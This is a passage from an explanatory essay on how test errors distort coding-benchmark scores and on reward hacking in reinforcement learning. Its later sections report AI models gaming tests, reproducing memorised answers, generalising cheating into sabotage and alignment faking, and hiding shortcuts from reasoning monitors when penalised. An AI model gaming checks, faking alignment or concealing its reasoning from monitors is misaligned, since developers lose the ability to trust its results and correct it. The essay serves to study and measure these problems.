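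On a task built from the complaint about February 1900, a model that wrote Patch C would score no better than one that wrote Patch A.

### Correcting a score for the tests' errors

Let *p* now stand for a model's pass rate, *a* for the rate at which the tests accept its incorrect patches, and *r* for the rate at which they reject its correct ones. Let *q* be the share of tasks for which its patch is really correct. A passing patch is either correct and accepted or incorrect and accepted, so

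*p* = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

Solving for *q* gives the true rate:

*q* = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*)

Two made-up models show how much this can matter:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct patch (*q*) | 70% | 60% |
| False acceptance (*a*) | 10% | 50% |
| False rejection (*r*) | 5% | 5% |
| Correct and accepted | 66.5% | 57% |
| Incorrect and accepted | 3% | 20% |
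| Score (*p*) | 69.5% | 77% |

Model Y is worse but scores 7.5 points higher. This can happen even with the same tests, if Model X's incorrect patches mostly crash while Model Y's resemble Patches A and B.

The correction therefore needs the tests' error rates, measured on each model's own patches. Audits usually report the share of passing patches that are wrong. That share can make a test suite look better than it is, because a strong model submits few wrong patches. Suppose a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks, an audit finds that 11% of its passing patches are wrong, and the tests reject 5% of correct patches. The model's patch is then correct on about 75% of tasks and wrong on about 25%. Wrong patches that passed make up 8.8% of all tasks, so the tests accepted about 35% of the wrong patches.

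The correction also increases uncertainty. On 500 tasks, Model Y's score of 77% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which grows to 4.2 points after the correction. If the false acceptance rate were 40% instead of 50%, the same score would mean that 67% of the patches were correct, not 60%. When *a* and *r* add up to 100%, the tests accept correct and incorrect patches equally often, so the score gives no information about how many patches are correct, and the formula divides by zero.

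### Tests that are too weak

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), an early audit of SWE-bench, looked mainly for wrong patches that had passed. It examined GPT-4 working through SWE-agent, which then led the leaderboard with 286 tasks (12.47%) listed as solved. The logs showed that all tests had passed for 251 of those tasks, and three researchers compared those 251 patches with the reference patches.

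They attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests. They judged 32 of these patches wrong and 37 incomplete, and the other 9 changed different files or functions from the reference patch. In another 82 cases, the issue or its comments contained the solution. Removing both groups left 91 patches and a score of 3.97%.

That drop overstates how many patches were wrong, since a patch copied from the issue may well be correct. Removing only the 78 passes blamed on weak tests would leave 7.5%. Some of the audit's verdicts are also doubtful. One of its examples of a wrong patch is for a Django class that stores a set's items as dictionary keys. The reference patch reverses the dictionary, and GPT-4's patch reverses its keys. The two should behave the same, because reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, but Aleithan and colleagues conclude that the outputs differ.

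### Tests that are too strict

By early 2026 the best models had reached about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI wanted to know why they failed the rest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

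In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't mention. For example, one task was to make the code checker pylint read type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. A working patch that used any other name for the function failed at once. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue didn't describe. For example, the issue in a SymPy task described one fault in a function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

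OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 has since scored 85.0% in the *SWE-Proof* experiments.

A model can pass such tests by reproducing a memorized answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the reference patch or exact wording from the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's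 identifier.

Overly strict tests favour models that have seen the benchmark in training, because such a model may use the required function name while another model's equally good patch fails for using a different one. The models therefore have different false rejection rates, and their scores need different corrections. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

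### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI retracted that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and this pipeline found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 (34.1%). The faults fell into four groups, shown here with examples from the February function:

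| Fault | February example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Low-coverage tests | No test for 2000 or 2100 | Patches A and B pass |
| Overly strict tests | A test imports a helper called `is_leap_year` | Patch C fails |
| Underspecified request | A test requires an error for the year 0, which nobody asked for | Patch C fails |
| Misleading request | The issue says that no century year is a leap year, but a test requires 29 for 2000 | A patch that follows the issue fails |

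Only the low-coverage tests inflate scores. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the pipeline assigned it to 4.1%, so most of the broken tasks seem to reject good patches. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, reports that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

OpenAI probably undercounted weak tests, because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes the tests isn't recorded as a failure. The *SWE-Proof* audit examined passing patches and judged most of them wrong. Agents can also copy known fixes. The rating company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

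### Grading whether a patch is fit to merge

Some newer benchmarks use more than tests to grade patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) presents 150 tasks that the AI company Cognition built with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are blockers, meaning faults that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The grading combines several methods:

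- Hidden tests check behaviour, and the project's own commands check that it still builds and follows its style rules.
- The grader runs the tests that the agent wrote on the original code, where they must fail.
- A scope check limits which files the patch may change and how many lines.
- If a good patch uses different names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests to it before they run.
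- A language model judges qualities such as readability.

Running the agent's tests on the original code shows whether they detect a difference, but not whether they are right. Suppose Patch B adds a test that requires 28 days for February 2000. The original function correctly returns 29, so the test fails on the old code, as required, even though the test is wrong. A language model used to adapt tests might also loosen an assertion while changing a name. Running the adapted tests on patches known to be wrong checks for this.

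Cognition does something similar before it accepts a task. The task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or lazy patch, then writes a valid patch that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. This tests for both false acceptance and false rejection. Lu, Pan and colleagues claim an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but describe it in one place as a lower false positive rate and in another as fewer errors of both kinds.

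A FrontierCode score measures something different from correctness. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new logging function. It used the function for the first line of each long warning but wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output was the same, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the logging function would not affect those lines. A maintainer might reasonably reject the patch for this, but it isn't wrong in the sense used for Patch B.

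Cognition keeps the tasks private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 also gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, for instance to find the solution. The public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. Graders can zero such runs without proving that the model knew it was cheating. For NIST, the US standards agency, what matters for a measurement is whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent. Counting such runs as successes also disadvantages models that respect that intent.

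### What to report with a score

Wu and colleagues propose recording five kinds of evidence for every verdict on a patch. The table applies them to Patch B, assuming a coding agent wrote it and could run all three tests while working.

| Evidence | What to record | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and exposure of tests | Who wrote the tests, and what the agent saw of them or their results | The agent saw everything |
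| Behaviour covered | Which inputs and requirements the tests check | One century year, and none divisible by 400 |
| Source of the expected answers | A person, a reference patch or a model, and any link to the patch's author | A person who knows the calendar |
| Execution | Software versions, which tests ran, skips, errors and timeouts | All three ran and passed |
| Final judgment | The rule for deciding, the evidence, and any disagreement | Incorrect, since it returns 28 for 2000 |

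These are descriptions, not scores to add up. Perfect records of how the tests ran would not make up for the missing test of the year 2000.

For a whole benchmark, the report should also state how many patches the agent generated for each task, how it chose one and when it stopped. Picking the best of fifty patches is different from submitting a single attempt. The report should count timeouts, crashes and undecided patches separately. Silently dropping runs that time out or crash changes which tasks the percentage covers.

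Reports should include how much the results of different checks overlap. In Wang and colleagues' audit of SWE-bench Verified, the projects' wider tests and PatchDiff together flagged 283 patches, including 45 that both flagged. Adding their separate totals would count those 45 twice and give 328. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether this kind of record leads to better decisions or whether different people would fill it in the same way.

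### Whether a ranking survives the unknown labels

Even a careful audit leaves some patches undecided. People who compare repair tools often count these as wrong and report a single winner. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, instead calculates whether any possible combination of the missing verdicts could change the winner. In this example, tools A and B each choose one patch for each of four bugs:

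| Bug | A's patch | B's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Same as B's | Same as A's |
| 3 | Unknown | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Unknown |

Let *x* be 1 if A's unknown patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *y* do the same for B's. Bug 2 cannot separate the tools, because a shared patch helps or hurts both equally. A's lead is therefore

(1 + *x* − *y*) / 4

A's lead over B ranges from 0 percentage points, if A's unknown patch is wrong and B's is correct, to 50, if the reverse is true. Nafis calls a comparison decided if this range excludes zero and open otherwise, so this one is open.

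More testing may help, but only if it targets the right patch. If a test shows that B's unknown patch is wrong, A leads by between 25 and 50 points and wins. If a test shows that A's unknown patch is wrong, A's lead is between 0 and 25 points, so the two could still be tied.

Without bug 1, the lead would be (*x* − *y*)/3, and testing could not identify a winner. A test can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is right, so testing could at most show that both unknown patches are wrong, which is a tie. Identifying a winner would take evidence that a patch is correct, such as a review or a proof. Anyone planning an expensive round of tests can check for this problem first by assuming that every unknown patch is wrong and seeing whether the lead is zero.

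Nafis applied the method to 55,466 candidate patches for 488 Java bugs, comparing a trained patch selector with 16 alternatives. Only 3.9% of the patches had no label, but 4 of the 16 comparisons were undecided, all against the selector's closest rivals. Counting every unlabelled patch as wrong would have put the selector ahead by 1.0, 1.8 and 3.1 points in three of these and tied it in the fourth. Later evidence confirmed the three leads. In the tied comparison, 34.7 hours of test runs could not have determined a winner, but rerunning 80 recorded failures of patches that copied the developers' fix did so in 0.8 hours.

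A clear win on one benchmark doesn't show that a method will win on others. The selector beat all 16 alternatives on these bugs, but on two other benchmarks it lost to a method that simply picks the patch generated most often.

The missing verdicts are a bigger problem for SWE-bench leaderboards, because hardly anyone has reviewed the passing patches. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 78%, and up to 20% of each model's passing patches are wrong, about the share that SWE-ABS rejected. If the tests reject no correct patches, the first model's true rate is between 64% and 80%, and the second's is between 62.4% and 78%. The first could be ahead by as much as 17.6 points or behind by as much as 14. On these assumptions, its lead would be certain only over a model that scored below 64%.

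Nafis also found an easy way to measure false rejection. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and if the fix lies entirely within the code that the model replaced, the copy should pass. On bugs where both models had produced copies, the archive recorded failures for 33.5% of GPT-4's copies and 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Applying the same correction to both models would therefore have been badly wrong.

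### When the grade becomes a reward

Developers also use tests to train coding models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, the tests grade each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely, whether or not they were correct. Unlike a benchmark, which only measures a model's habits, this process changes them.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly training can reinforce test gaming. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt at a hard task 99% of the time and passes the tests in 10% of those attempts. The other 1% of the time, it special-cases the tests and always passes. After each round, the developer trains the model to reproduce its passing attempts in the same proportions. Because gaming passes ten times as often as honest work, the ratio of gaming to honest attempts rises tenfold each round.

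| Round | Attempts that game the tests | Pass rate | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 11% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 9% | 18% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 91% | 92% | 0.9% |

The pass rate rises from 11% to 92% while correct patches almost disappear. Real training also improves honest work, so the outcome is rarely this extreme. But in this example the false acceptance rate rose from about 1% to about 92% with the same tests, which is why a correction measured before training can't be reused afterwards.

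Overly strict tests also harm training. If they reject Patch C for lacking a helper called `is_leap_year`, the model gets no reward for a correct solution and may learn to guess names instead.

Training can reward test gaming only if the model does it at least occasionally. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help developers find the tasks that encourage test gaming before it spreads.

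A model may learn to adapt its gaming to the situation rather than repeat a fixed trick. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success earned points. A model that rarely games tasks under a strict grader may therefore do so more often on a project with weak tests.

### Wider misbehaviour after learning to game tests

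In November 2025 Anthropic published experiments on whether a model that learns to game tests also starts to misbehave in other ways. The researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, taken from Anthropic's own training.

The model learned to cheat, and around the time it was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts, it began to do worse on all six measures of misbehaviour. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage work, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers penalised cheating in a comparison run on the same tasks, the misbehaviour scores did not rise, so practice on the coding tasks alone was not the cause.

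*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a reply to this work, lists three countermeasures that worked in Anthropic's experiments:

- Preventing the cheating itself.
- Using more varied safety training. Training on ordinary chat prompts had made the model behave well in chat but not when it worked as an agent.
- Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in these tasks, which researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer comes with the wider misbehaviour.

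Only the first of these addresses the problem for someone who needs correct patches. A model trained with inoculation prompting may be less dangerous in general but still write Patch A.

Other researchers have had mixed results. The same reply describes a reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute, which trained open models from the Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS families on programming-contest tasks. The models consistently learned to game the tests, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs. In the reply's own experiments, models that learned only through reinforcement learning gamed the tests without severe misbehaviour. Anthropic's synthetic documents may therefore have contributed to its result, although the models and tasks also differed. Wider misbehaviour looks like a real risk of learning to game tests, but not an automatic consequence.

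According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic later paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning to do from the training data.

### Penalising what a model admits

Preventing cheating requires detecting it, and one easy way to detect it is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Models often write that they are about to take a shortcut. A developer might be tempted to penalise such statements in training.

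*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the disclosed shortcuts would therefore have overstated the model's improvement.

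The penalty worked in the same way as the test reward. It made admissions less likely, but a model can avoid admitting to a shortcut either by not taking it or by not mentioning it. Google cites this example to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In the UK institute's reproduction, a common training penalty for drifting too far from the original model also made the written reasoning less faithful to what the model did.

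If a developer trains a model against the verdicts of a monitor that reads its reasoning, the monitor may report fewer violations because the model's reasoning no longer mentions them. The developer can still penalise shortcuts found in the patch itself, such as an edited test or a hard-coded answer. To check whether the penalty works, the developer needs held-out tests and a sample of human reviews, neither of which should feed into the reward.
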